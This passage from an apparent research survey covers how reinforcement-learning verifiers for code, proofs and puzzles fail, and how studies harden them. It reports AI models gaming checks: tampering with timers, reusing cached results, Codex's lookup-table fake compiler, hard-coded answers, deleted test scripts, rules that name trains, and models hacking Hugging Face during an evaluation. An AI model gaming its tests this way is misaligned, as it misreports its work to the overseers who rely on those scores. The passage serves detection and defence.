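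Network access raises the same problem, since an agent may find a solution online. Thaman ran every condition without a network, so the experiment can't show how much blocking access contributed. Blocking access also works only if the model can't bypass the block. Roth and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation.

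### When the verifier must run the submission

A verifier that measures speed has to run the submitted program, which can then interfere with the verifier. Moving the verifier to a separate container is not enough, because the program runs in that container too.

A verifier can be exploited if the submission shares memory with the reference program. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model on KernelBench, found that the benchmark ran the reference immediately before the submission, so the submission could inherit the reference's results from memory and pass after computing only part of the answer. *Kevin* reversed the order. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) isolates the reference's output for the same reason. It also restores the numerical settings before timing the reference, in case the submission has changed them. Its prompts tell the agent to write genuine optimisations, but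 it treats those instructions as guidance, not enforcement.

Timing is harder to protect. During training, the policy in *CUDA-L1* (2025) learned to move work outside the part of the computation that the timer measured. Speedup is a ratio, so slowing the reference also inflates it. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, one attacker that could read the verifier slowed the reference, and the verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times.

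Putting the timer where a submission can't tamper with it helps only if the timer measures the right work. Zeng and colleagues ran their KernelBench timer in a separate process, but it recorded only work on the GPU, and Opus 5 later found an exploit that did the computation elsewhere. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each submission inside a complete AI framework and times all the work done there, in any thread or process. It also checks the whole AI model's accuracy, which drops if the submission returns old results. *CANN Bench* (2026) gives credit for speed only if the evaluator can attribute the measured time to the submitted program.

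*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions from an optimisation agent, 14.5% of the total, and classified the exploits. These results give an idea of how much isolation could catch. The last column below is an inference from how each flaw works.

| Flaw | Share of all submissions | Would isolation stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at lower precision than the task requires | 6.4% | No, the flaw is in the submitted computation |
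| Altering the timing functions | 3.3% | Yes, with a timer the program cannot reach |
| Doing work that the timer does not record | 2.5% | Only if the timer covers all the work |
| Reusing results from earlier runs | 1.6% | Not reliably, because it also takes fresh inputs |

Isolation therefore does not fix the most common flaw. To catch it, a verifier would have to check the precision of the computation or test inputs on which the lower precision produces a visible error.

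Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, found a similar limit. Their optimisation system averaged a 3.13x speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49x after they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. These included tasks whose output hardly varied with the input, which a program can exploit without touching the verifier. Their benchmark, robust-kbench, therefore relies mainly on varied inputs and several timing methods. The drop in speedup measures the effect of faulty tasks, so it isn't evidence for isolation.

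*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used file permissions during training to prevent the agent from editing the testing and timing scripts, and gave it no web search. The verifier also tried five random inputs per problem and blocked calls to ready-made library functions. The trained model wrote correct programs for 98.8% of KernelBench problems, up from 74.0% before training. It is unclear how much the protections contributed, because the project also introduced new training data and changed the training algorithm. File permissions are a weaker barrier than a separate process, because they protect a script on disk but not a function in memory if the submission runs in the same process.

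### A fixed answer field in mathematics

In mathematics, the output specification can be a single field, such as the marked box in *DeepSeek-R1*. If the model has no tools and submits only text, it has no files to tamper with, so most of the safeguards that Zeng and colleagues need are unnecessary.

Such a field would have disabled the trigger word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, because a checker that compares only the boxed number with the key ignores the working. It would not have helped with their verifier that accepted near-misses, because its comparison was faulty.

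A strict field creates false negatives when a model puts the right answer in the wrong place or adds punctuation that the checker can't handle. This seems to matter less in training than in a one-off evaluation of a model that has never trained with the checker, because during training the policy can learn the format, just as the models of Egashira and colleagues could avoid the forbidden LaTeX bracket.

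When the model can submit only a final answer, its reasoning goes unchecked. A formal proof also restricts what the model can submit, but it includes the reasoning, and a small program accepts or rejects each step.

### Text that a judge has to read

Open-ended work can't be submitted through an equally narrow field. The policy can influence the judge through the same reply that the judge scores. A designer can run the judge on another machine and stop the policy from editing the judge's instructions or the rubric, but the judge still has to read the reply.

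The remaining options are to limit how much the judge reads or what it decides. HealthBench limits the decision to one criterion per call, but every call still includes the reply. A shorter input also wouldn't correct a judge that misreads the criterion. The training judge that Mahmoud and colleagues examined sometimes gave credit when a reply met only one of two requirements, and it could make the same mistake when given only a single relevant sentence.

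Zeng and colleagues limited the input of a judge with a different job, deciding whether a rewarded attack was really a hack. During the repair rounds, this judge received at most 4,000 characters of the task description, 12,000 characters summarising the attack and the last 3,000 characters of the verifier's transcript. Its instructions gave the transcript priority over the attacker's own account, which is sensible because an attacker has less control over the transcript. But none of their ablations varied the input limits, so the results don't show whether these made the judge harder to mislead.

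Zeng and colleagues' separate audit of benchmarks provides a little more evidence. In that audit, a judge read attack records, which the software truncated if they were too long. The team checked the first 49 environments where the judge had confirmed a hack and found no false positives. They did not report a similar check for missed hacks, which truncation would be likely to cause if it removed the decisive step.

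Lange and colleagues instead used language-model judges only to decide which programs to test. Three judges predicted whether each proposed program would compile, use memory correctly and produce the right numbers. Their predictions were 73% to 82% accurate, and they were used to choose four of eight proposals for hardware tests. With this filter, the share of tested programs that were valid rose from 55–70% to 80–85% on the simpler of two kinds of task. A program that misled the judges gained nothing unless it also passed the hardware tests. Medical advice usually has no such second test, so the judge's verdict becomes the reward.

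## Checking proofs and programs against a formal statement

A proof assistant checks a complete proof of a precisely stated theorem, including the reasoning that an answer key leaves out. Most of the research on mathematics below uses Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs as code. The same approach works for programs if someone has specified exactly what the program should do. In both domains, the check itself rarely fails, and most errors come from a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author intended.

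### How Lean checks a proof

A person or a model translates the theorem into a formal statement, such as "for every natural number n, n + 0 = n". The policy submits a proof, usually as a list of commands called tactics. Lean expands the tactics into a complete argument in a basic logical language and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks every step. A step is valid only if it follows, under a fixed set of rules, from an axiom, a definition, a hypothesis or an earlier result. The kernel rejects any argument with an invalid step, so mistakes in the tactics or guesses by the policy can't get an invalid proof accepted.

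The software around a proof checker's kernel can fail. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one tactic report success when the kernel had not properly checked the theorem. The bug affected at least three of the published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that learned to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. This weakens the argument in a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, cited by Gupta and Joshi, which presents reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as nearly free of reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a proof checker.

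Anyone who uses Lean as a verifier therefore needs several checks besides the kernel's:

- The proof must contain no placeholders. Lean lets an author mark a proof as unfinished, and it then treats the unproved statement as an axiom that later code can cite.
- The proof must use only permitted axioms, since an axiom that asserts the theorem would make the proof trivial. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof.
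- The theorem must be the one that the designer set, or the policy could prove an easier one.
- The proof must not rely on running compiled code. One tactic does this, and it extends trust from the kernel to the whole compiler, where known bugs have made it possible to prove false statements.

The Lean community released a tool called comparator that allows only a conservative list of axioms and forbids the tactic that relies on compiled code. Comparator would not have caught the bug behind the three faulty proofs, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend using a patched version of Lean.

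Fixes to the proof checker transfer easily to new problems because the same software checks every theorem. An error in one theorem's formal statement affects only that theorem and usually needs its own repair.

### A statement that is true for an empty reason

CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, once contained a formal statement whose hypotheses contradicted each other. It involved a sequence W and the smallest number N of places after which W repeats. The formal version expressed "smallest" as a hypothesis:

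*For every N′ smaller than N, W does not repeat after N′ places.*

The problem probably arose because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Every sequence matches itself when shifted by zero places, so zero counts as a period. Because zero is smaller than any positive N, no sequence can satisfy the hypothesis.

A statement of the form "if H, then C" is true whenever H is impossible. A proof can derive a contradiction from H and conclude C without any combinatorics, and the kernel correctly accepts it. The same argument would also prove "if H, then not C". Requiring N′ to be greater than zero would fix the statement.

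Other statements go wrong because Lean defines arithmetic for every input. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 and 2 / 0 both equal 0. Some formal statements also omit part of the question, such as a request to say when an inequality becomes an equality. Sometimes the original problem is wrong. A problem in the benchmark ProverBench gives a formula for all whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, but two variables are swapped, so the formula misses the solution x = 1, y = 4.

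### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search formal statements for such faults. One checks divisions and raises a warning if it can't prove that the divisor is nonzero. Others look for counterexamples or contradictory hypotheses. The programs produced 4,833 findings across 13 released versions of five benchmarks, and 398 of these were mechanically proven defects. The table shows one version of each benchmark.

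| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F (v2c) | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet (original) | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Neither total is an error rate, because one problem can produce several findings, the totals count overlapping versions separately, and many findings are false alarms. More than half of the proven defects are in ProverBench, where the programs flagged 199 uses of axioms or placeholders. The other four benchmarks in the table have between 1 and 2.5 proven defects per 100 problems. The true number of faulty statements is probably higher, because these programs can't compare a statement with the problem it is supposed to express.

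Language models can attempt that comparison, but they can't yet do it reliably. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but about three in four of the problems it flagged had no error. That is good enough for choosing which statements a person should read first. As an automatic filter, it would discard many sound problems, which matters less if there are plenty of others.

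Faulty statements can raise or lower a model's score. The team corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove, and two prover models that had solved none of them then solved three and two. Provers' scores fell when the team tested them on a corrected version of ProofNet, which had originally included statements that were too weak. In training, weak statements are likely to do more harm than impossible ones, because they reward proofs that avoid the difficult part of the problem, while the model learns nothing from an impossible statement.

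An unexpectedly easy proof can also expose a faulty statement. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version was weaker than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the error until the trivial proof appeared. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) instructs an AI auditor to look for such errors by testing special cases and searching for simple proofs or disproofs. *FMC* (2025) instead translates each formal statement back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original problem. That comparison could miss an error if the model misreads the same term in both directions.

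### Formalising answers before proving them

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, used Lean to train models on 7,500 maths problems without an answer key. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. A language model translates the problem and the candidate into a formal statement.
3. A language model checks whether the statement matches the problem.
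4. A prover model tries to prove the statement, and Lean checks the proof.
5. If the proof succeeds, answers that match the candidate earn 1 and the others earn 0.

On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers this pipeline accepted were correct (its precision), and it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers (its recall). A language-model judge had a precision of 75.9% and a recall of 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the pipeline's wrong acceptances mainly to the translation and the check on it, not to Lean's kernel. The rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested had a precision of at least 99% on similar problems, but they need an answer key. Formal checking can therefore substitute for a missing answer key here, but it works less well than checking against a good one.

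Recall rose from about 30% when the prover had one attempt to nearly 90% when it had 16, while precision stayed around 85%. The trained models reached similar accuracy in both cases, which fits the evidence that false negatives mostly slow learning down.

When no proof succeeds, the procedure slightly penalises the most common answer and divides a small reward among the others according to how many of them agree. This fallback mattered a great deal. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks after training with different rewards.

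| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Proof, with the fallback | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Proof, with no reward if unproved | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Language-model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |

With the fallback, training worked about as well as with an answer key. Without it, the proof-based reward did slightly worse than the judge on two of the three models despite its higher precision, partly because proofs were often missing. Early in the largest model's training, the pipeline could prove the candidate for only 53% of problems, rising to 71% by step 400.

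### Verified programs

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, allows similar checks on code. A programmer writes a specification, which states what inputs a method accepts and what must be true of its output. The verifier translates the program and the specification into logical formulas. An automatic solver then tries to prove that every permitted input leads to a permitted output, whereas unit tests can only try particular inputs.

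In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 programming tasks with Dafny specifications. A program earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify. The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, which implies that at least 53% of the programs verified after training.

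However, many of the specifications may have been too weak. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the answer be at least 0, so a program that always returned 0 passed. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called it. The cowbell program is wrong, but the farm program returns the right area and counts as a false positive only if the aim was for the model to work out the formula.

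Tan's verifier rejected programs that changed the specification or disabled checking. These safeguards ensure that the policy proves its program meets the given specification, but they can't detect that the specification is weak. Tan inspected only five validation tasks in detail, so the thesis doesn't measure how often weak specifications allowed a trivial solution.

The closest estimate of how often specifications are bad comes from Tan's repair of the dataset, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored the specifications of 2,334 Dafny tasks for faithfulness to the original task, how much of the solution they revealed, and difficulty. Tan kept 1,149 tasks (49%), but only 29% of those from the source used in the first experiment. The removal rates overstate the share of bad specifications because the filter also removed tasks that were merely too easy.

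When Tan trained on the filtered tasks, the average held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filter had made the reward harder to earn by shortcuts, but it had also left fewer tasks on which the model succeeded some of the time, and GRPO needs those to learn. A later run did better with a 30-billion-parameter model that was allowed up to four attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan's abstract compares the 31.1% with the smaller model's final 9.7%, but the model, the reward and the number of attempts all differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the error messages helped.

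Weak specifications are a more direct problem when the policy writes them. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. The models learned to write weak specifications, which verified easily, so the team added a reward based on whether the new specification logically implied a reference one. This reward requires a good reference specification for every program.

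*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by testing the specification. It runs the program on chosen inputs and changes the recorded outputs to wrong ones, which a good specification should reject. The score is the fraction rejected. Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list, and the specification says only that the result for a non-empty list is at least as large as every number in it. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, that specification rejects 3 but allows 14 and 100. It also allows any answer for an empty list. If the wrong outputs are these three and one for an empty list, the specification scores 0.25. If it also requires the result for a non-empty list to be in that list, the score rises to 0.75. A specification that is always true would score 0.

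During training, a specification earns this score only if the program also verifies against it. On a benchmark of programs unlike the training data, the trained 7-billion-parameter model had a verification success rate 50% higher than a model trained only on examples, and its specifications scored 26% higher on the wrong-output tests. Both gains are relative. The tests treat whatever the program does as correct, so a specification that describes a bug can still score perfectly. They also cover a finite set of outputs, so the method still depends on somebody choosing good tests.

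Formal checking transfers from mathematics to code, but some remedies for weak formal statements don't. Running a program can produce wrong outputs for testing its specification, but a theorem usually has no program to run. Searching for contradictory assumptions should work in both domains. Even between proof assistants, Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect the categories of error to carry over but not the individual checks, because each system has its own rules for arithmetic and axioms.

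### Tasks without a formal statement

Writing formal statements is slow. Yan and colleagues cite an effort in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to specify 50 beginner-level programs. Much open-ended work can't be formally specified at all, because nobody has an exact definition of a clear explanation or a tactful reply. If someone proposed a formal definition of "clear", people who disagree about whether an explanation is clear would disagree about the definition instead.

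Formal checking can extend to arguments written in ordinary language if they are first translated into a formal language. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' written proofs into Lean step by step. Experts reviewed 137 of these proofs and judged 56 fully correct. The system wrongly reported an error in 11 of the 56 and called another 4 incomplete, so it did not accept 27% of the correct proofs. Most prose is much harder to formalise than mathematical arguments like these.

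A formal check may also cover only part of a task. In Arunkumar and colleagues' access-control experiment, for example, the exact program could check which features an explanation cited, but not whether the explanation was easy to follow. Medical advice could in principle be divided in the same way. A program could compare a recommended dose with a safe limit, but a language model would first have to extract the drug, the dose and the patient's weight from the conversation, and any mistake it made would pass into the formal check. A judge would still have to decide whether the reply explained the risks well.

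## Stronger tests and held-out tests for code

Few programs come with a formal specification, so most verifiers for code rely on tests. A developer can add extra tests to the reward, so that a program must pass more checks to earn credit, or hold them out to find programs that fit only the rewarded tests.

Suppose a program passes ten rewarded tests by looking up the expected answers in a table. It will fail if ten more tests are added to the reward, but a policy that can read the new tests can add their answers to the table. Ten held-out tests expose the lookup however long the table gets. They don't stop the policy from collecting the reward, though, and if a developer keeps choosing the model with the best held-out score, this selection gradually optimises for those tests too. Neither rewarded nor held-out tests catch a bug that none of their inputs trigger.

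### More tests in the reward

EvalPlus (Liu et al., 2023) generated extra tests for HumanEval and MBPP, two popular sets of short programming exercises, and showed how limited their usual test suites were. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, counts an average of 3.1 tests per task in MBPP and 105.4 in the extended MBPP+. MBPP+ also has errors, including wrong tests and wrong reference solutions that users have reported for individual tasks.

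Extra tests add little if they all resemble each other. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a contest problem in which a program must compute the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks the whole path from each node. Paths in a random tree are short, so the program finishes in time on random tests, but it needs about five billion steps on a single chain of 100,000 nodes.

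He and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write several kinds of test. The model writes some small inputs directly. It also writes programs that generate large random inputs or inputs designed to defeat a particular flawed solution, such as the chain. Another program discards inputs that break the problem's rules. Up to eight correct solutions written by humans then compute the expected outputs, and the method relies on those outputs only if two of the solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

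The resulting dataset, HardTests, covers 26,600 problems. He et al. compared verdicts from its tests and from those of two older datasets, TACO and CodeContests, with verdicts from official contest tests. Each table cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over four difficulty levels.

| Author of the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% / 79.0% | 51.6% / 86.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
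| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 75.4% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| Human programmers | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

HardTests accepted more of the correct programs than either older suite, whether people or models wrote them. It was also better at rejecting models' wrong programs, but on human programs its precision was slightly below TACO's. He and colleagues attribute the difference to slow programs, which made up 30.0% of the models' wrong programs and 14.9% of the human ones. Much of the gain came from the inputs designed to defeat flawed solutions. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding them raised precision from 64.7% to 79.2% and lowered recall by only 0.3 points. A stronger suite therefore helps more when it targets the mistakes that the policy makes.

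He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests as the reward and once with their own tests, HardTests. On 105 other problems, the model's single-attempt accuracy was 38.5% before training, 37.0% after training with TACO and 39.4% after training with HardTests. One problem is worth about one percentage point, so these differences mean little. The share of problems solved within ten attempts is more encouraging, at 64.8% with HardTests and 57.1% with TACO, but that gap is eight problems and comes from one training run with each set of tests.

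### Wrong patches that pass on SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model must write a patch, which is a change to the project's code. The patch must pass tests that the project's developers wrote to check their own patch, so the tests may miss mistakes in other patches. One task in the web framework Django requires converting a password to text before passing it to another program. The tests included only passwords that were already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed.

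*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened these suites in two stages. First, GPT-5 read the report and the correct patch and wrote new tests, including some for affected lines that no test had yet run. Second, it wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests, and three models voted on whether each was really wrong. If a wrong patch also passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to reject it.

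The 30 highest-ranked agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the stronger ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The first stage alone exposed at least one wrong patch on 198 tasks, and both stages together on 251. An earlier method, UTBoost, also generated tests with a language model but did not look for specific gaps, and it rejected only 105 patches.

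The same procedure worked on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers four programming languages. Agents' scores there fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The method therefore transferred, but it has to produce new tests for each task, because a test for the Django password bug is useless for any other. On SWE-bench Verified, strengthening a task cost about $5.

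Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked the original test suites by having Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that were meant to be wrong but still pass the tests. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it succeeded on 9 in the first round and on 14 after up to three rounds, in which it could learn from failed attempts. On R2E-Gym, a collection of software tasks for training, it had only one attempt per task and succeeded on 4 of 16 usable tasks.

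These samples are so small that, even if both were random, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and from 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym. The SWE-bench sample covers only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects. Running the tests proved that a patch passed, but Rajan describes no separate check that it was wrong, so the count relies on Claude having followed its instructions.

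Rajan also looked at 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found that they passed the hackable tasks 14 percentage points more often than other tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult. This suggests that weak tests inflate models' scores even when nobody tells the models to cheat. Rajan's 95% interval of 12 to 16 points is probably too narrow, because every submission was scored on the same 14 hackable and 35 other tasks.

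### Checking new tests against a correct solution

Repairing a weak suite with a language model can introduce faulty tests. Rajan's repair procedure is designed to catch them:

1. A language model writes a test that is meant to reject a known wrong patch.
2. The software adds the test to the project's own test file, applies the correct patch and runs the test. If the correct patch fails, the software discards the test and asks for another.
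3. If the correct patch passes, a judge reads the test three times and decides by majority vote whether it would reject the wrong patch.
4. The loop ends when the judge considers every known wrong patch covered, or after three rounds.

Rajan first tried this on 11 tasks without the second step, and the judge marked 10 as repaired. Rajan then ran 8 of the 24 tests that the judge had endorsed. Six failed on the correct patch, one worked as intended, and the test runner could not load the last. One of the six checked that a Django function decodes HTML characters, but the function is meant to encode them. The judge had identified what each broken test was meant to check but had not detected that it was broken.

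With the second step in place, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct patch. The judge never saw those 65, so the direct evidence that judges miss such faults comes from the smaller sample of eight. The procedure repaired 9 of the 11 tasks. Rajan estimates that discarding faulty tests without asking for replacements would have repaired only 3. A plain request for more tests worked as well as one that asked for a different approach.

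The figure of 9 is still the judge's count, because the procedure runs each new test only on the correct patch and relies on the judge to predict the result on the wrong one. Running the test on the wrong patch too would show the actual result.

This check also can't detect a test that is too strict. If a test requires the exact wording of an error message in the correct patch, that patch passes and an equally good one with different wording fails. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking a model to remove such details, and by relaxing tests that rejected patches the three models had judged equivalent to the correct one. They then inspected all 500 suites by hand and found that 53 still contained tests that were too strict, which they corrected before calculating the results above. Leaving out those 53 tasks instead would have given 1,683 rejected patches. They describe 53 out of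 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of suites with tests that were too strict, and the share of correct patches rejected could be higher or lower.

A second correct solution helps if it differs from the first. Contest problems often have many correct solutions, so He et al. could use up to eight, but a bug report usually has only the patch the developers accepted.

### Tests that reject correct work

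Overly strict tests were already common in SWE-bench Verified before anyone added more tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). The audit covered tasks that a model often failed, so this rate is weak evidence about the other 362, but 82 faulty tasks are already 16% of the benchmark.

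In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation. For one task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem but names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

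A model can pass an overly strict test if it remembers the original patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. An overly strict test can therefore reward memorisation and reject valid solutions based on the description. Running the test on the original patch does not reveal either problem.

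OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). The faults included overly strict tests, tests that let incomplete work pass, and vague or misleading task descriptions.

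The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Yu and colleagues exposed at least one wrong patch on half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and report a comparable rate for their sample from SWE-bench Pro. The studies counted different things, but the gap is probably also partly due to method. Yu and colleagues ran new tests on thousands of real patches, which can reveal weaknesses that a reader of the original tests would miss.

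### Held-out tests as detectors

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared held-out tests with two other ways to detect reward hacking. Three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, attempted 154 hard contest problems with models from 2025. Each agent worked in a folder containing the tests and the script that ran them, and could edit both. Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. They also flagged edits to the test files and had judges read the problem and the finished program. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

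The held-out tests flagged 14 programs. Seven were hacks, such as programs with hard-coded answers, and three were heuristics that worked only for common inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristics, all by Claude Code, passed every test, including the held-out ones. The held-out tests were drawn at random from the same collection as the visible tests, so kinds of input that were rare in one were probably rare in the other.

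Detecting file edits was less useful. Gemini deleted the test script in several runs, but only after its program had passed. The one time it changed the script, its program was also correct. Edit detection also misses hard-coded answers, because they leave the test files untouched.

The judges did best. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and caught every known hack. However, there were only 12 confirmed cases of hacking or similar behaviour. People also did not read most of the programs that no detector had flagged, so some hacks may have gone unnoticed. Contest programs are short, and Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in larger projects. They cite earlier work in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

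Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tried held-out tests on much longer tasks. They asked agents to build 30 complete systems, each from a written specification, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (110,000 lines). The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test combines all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference program passes both suites.

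Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the held-out tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how the researchers organised its search for better programs. The gap tended to be wider on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000.

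One of the largest gaps between visible and held-out scores came from a fake C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through a real compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, where its own "compiler" looked them up. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

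Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. An honest programmer who ran out of time could produce the same result, so although held-out tests can show that a program is wrong, someone still has to read it to find out whether the agent cheated.

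Zhao and colleagues then added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the held-out suite unchanged. The gap shrank from 35 to 9 points on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly moved on several other tasks. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but had no reason to, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it. That fits the experiments with artificial verifier errors, where the damage depended partly on what else the model could learn to do for the reward. They trained no model in this experiment, so it shows only how agents respond to tests while they work.

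### Coding tasks without a trusted solution

All of these methods need a program the verifier can run and a way to know what its output should be, usually a trusted solution. He et al. had known-correct programs for 68% of the contest problems they collected and had to leave out the rest. The method of Yu et al. needs the developers' own patch, and SpecBench needs a complete reference system for every task. A company that asks an agent to build a new product has none of these, because the product doesn't exist yet.

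Even a trusted solution may give only one of several acceptable outputs. A quarter of the problems in HardTests needed a special program to compare answers, for instance because the order of a list did not matter. In Gabor and colleagues' benchmark, the tests for some problems accepted only one output when the description allowed others, or broke the problem's own rules. Agents hacked these problems much more often. Codex hard-coded answers in four of the nine ambiguous problems, compared with one of the 145 others.

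Some requirements don't affect a program's output, so tests of that output can't check them. Two programs can pass the same tests even if one is easy to maintain and the other repeats the same block of code forty times. A test can check that a button submits a form, but not that a new user will understand what the button does. For logic puzzles and rubric-graded answers, researchers can vary the problem or the criteria to get something like a held-out test, but a reviewer or a judge still has to assess whether code is readable or an interface is clear.

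## Varying the problem or the rubric so that shortcuts fail

Held-out unit tests expose memorised outputs by changing the inputs. Many other shortcuts depend on one detail of the check, such as the names in a puzzle, the numbers in a maths problem or the criteria in a rubric. If a designer changes that detail without invalidating correct work, the shortcut should fail.

### Renaming the trains in a logic puzzle

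Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested models on puzzles that describe some trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the labels. A tiny version has two trains:

- train0 has a red car and goes east.
- train1 has a blue car and goes west.

A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But the usual verifier only applies the answer to the given trains and compares the resulting labels with the true ones, so it also accepts "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which explains nothing.

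To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car, keep the colours and other attributes the same, and run the verifier again on the same answer. Suppose train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The red-car rule still labels both trains correctly, but the list fails because it gives no label to t1 or t2. An answer that passes before the renaming and fails after it counts as a shortcut. Helff and colleagues call this isomorphic perturbation testing, since the two versions of the puzzle have the same logical structure. The model doesn't have to answer again, so the test only adds a second run of the verifier.

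A ban on plain lists would not have caught both shortcuts. GPT-5 mini once listed ten trains by name, but GPT-5 wrote what looked like a proper rule, in which a train goes east if it has car0_1 or one of several other named cars. Renaming the trains and cars exposes both. It would not expose a rule that spells out the colour, length and load of every eastbound train. That rule contains no names, so a verifier would need new trains to catch it.

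The table shows results for some of the models, each of which attempted 1,000 puzzles. Accuracy counts only answers that pass after the renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Accuracy, hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
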